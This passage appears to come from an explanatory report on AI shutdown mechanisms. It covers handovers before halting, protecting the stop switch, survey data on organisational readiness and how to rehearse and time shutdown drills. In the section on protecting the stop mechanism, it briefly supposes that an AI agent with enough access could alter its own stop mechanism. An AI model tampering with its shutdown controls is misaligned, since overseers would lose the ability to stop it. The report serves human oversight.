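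Dependence is growing in services people cannot easily do without. Koon Ghee Wee, in *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* (2026), notes that about half of England's National Health Service trusts have AI tools to help radiologists review chest X-rays, and that 86% of UK financial firms report using AI. These figures measure use, which is not yet dependence. Radiologists can still read X-rays without the tool if the hospital has kept enough of them.

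### When a halt needs a handover

Sometimes the fallback has to be running before the halt, because an abrupt stop can itself do harm, for example by setting off a runaway reaction in a chemical plant. Even in an emergency, a US court that halts dangerous work must let in the people needed to shut it down "in a safe and orderly manner".

Perez imagines an AI agent that allocates a country's electricity and diverts power from the desalination plants that supply most of its drinking water. Halting the agent would not restart the plants, which might need days to recover. Losing such plants is a real danger. In early September 2026, a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. Operators of such a system should take over the controls before disconnecting the agent, unless it is doing too much damage to wait. They also need enough stored water to last until the plants are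 running again.

### Protecting the stop mechanism

In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers designed it to reprogram the safety controllers, the computers that bring a plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. According to Perez, investigators found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

Without that mistake, the plant might have kept running normally with safety controllers that an attacker could disable. A compromised stop mechanism can look exactly like a sound one until someone needs it. The accident also showed the value of failing closed, since the controllers shut the process down when they failed.

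An AI system's stop mechanism is mostly software too, so outsiders could attack it in the same way, and an agent with enough access could alter it. The mechanism needs separate accounts and its own restricted network, and someone should regularly compare its code with a trusted copy held elsewhere. Even then, only a test can show that the button still stops the system.

### How many organisations are ready

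Few organisations seem to run such tests. ISACA (2026), an association for professionals in IT audit, security and related fields, polled more than 3,400 of these professionals worldwide. Of those polled, 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system because of a security incident. Another 32% believed it could do so within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. ISACA reported separately that in Europe 59% did not know, and 21% said their organisation could do it within half an hour.

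ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Another 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process.

The poll measures what individuals know, so it does not show that 56% of organisations are unable to stop their systems. A privacy officer may not know what the operations engineer can do in five minutes. ISACA also sells training in managing AI risks and has an interest in finding gaps. Still, since only 12% report a regularly tested process, most of the 32% who expect to finish within an hour must be relying on an estimate that nobody tests regularly.

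### What to rehearse, and how often

The insurer should test the switch, the contacts, the restore and the manual fallback separately, because they go wrong for different reasons.

| Test | How often | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Press the switch on the live system | Monthly, and after any major change | The bank, the contractor and the provider all see activity stop |
| Ring everyone on the contact list | Monthly, sometimes at night | Someone with authority answers within 15 minutes |
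| Restore an earlier version and a backup | Every three months | The restored system decides a set of old claims as expected |
| Work without the system | Twice a year, for a full day | Handlers decide every urgent claim that day |

These intervals are judgements, but a simple calculation helps to choose them. If hidden faults appear in the switch at a rate of λ a month, and only a test every T months reveals them, the chance that the switch is broken when someone needs it is roughly

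λ × T / 2,

as long as λ × T is small. With one fault every hundred months on average, a yearly test leaves a 6% chance of failure and a monthly test 0.5%. Telephone numbers go out of date much faster than switches do, so a yearly check of the contact list is nearly useless.

Monthly half-hour pauses would cost the insurer about 6,000 euros a year by the earlier estimate. A hospital or a power company should practise on a copy of the system first and use the live one only when a safe handover is ready. Some drills should be unannounced, because staff who know when a drill is coming will be ready for it.

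### What to measure

A drill that begins when someone presses the button leaves out noticing the problem and deciding to stop the system, which usually take longest. The insurer can start the drill earlier by planting a fault. For example, it can add a few made-up claims, have the software wrongly reject them, and hold back the rejection letters. Timing starts at the first wrong rejection.

| Time | Event | Measure |
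|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The software wrongly rejects a made-up claim | |
| 11:20 | A handler reports it | 80 minutes to detect |
| 11:35 | The head of claims orders a pause | 15 minutes to decide |
| 11:41 | Four of five sites confirm that activity has stopped | 80% of sites confirmed |
| 12:20 | The mailing contractor confirms | 45 minutes to halt |
| 16:00 | The system passes its checks and resumes | 3 hours 40 minutes to restore |

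The insurer should record 45 minutes as its time to halt, even though most of the system stopped within six. An average across the five sites would be under 14 minutes and would hide the one site that could still send letters after the others had stopped. The most helpful improvement would be a direct line to the contractor's night supervisor, which might save half an hour. A faster switch could save at most six minutes at the first four sites.
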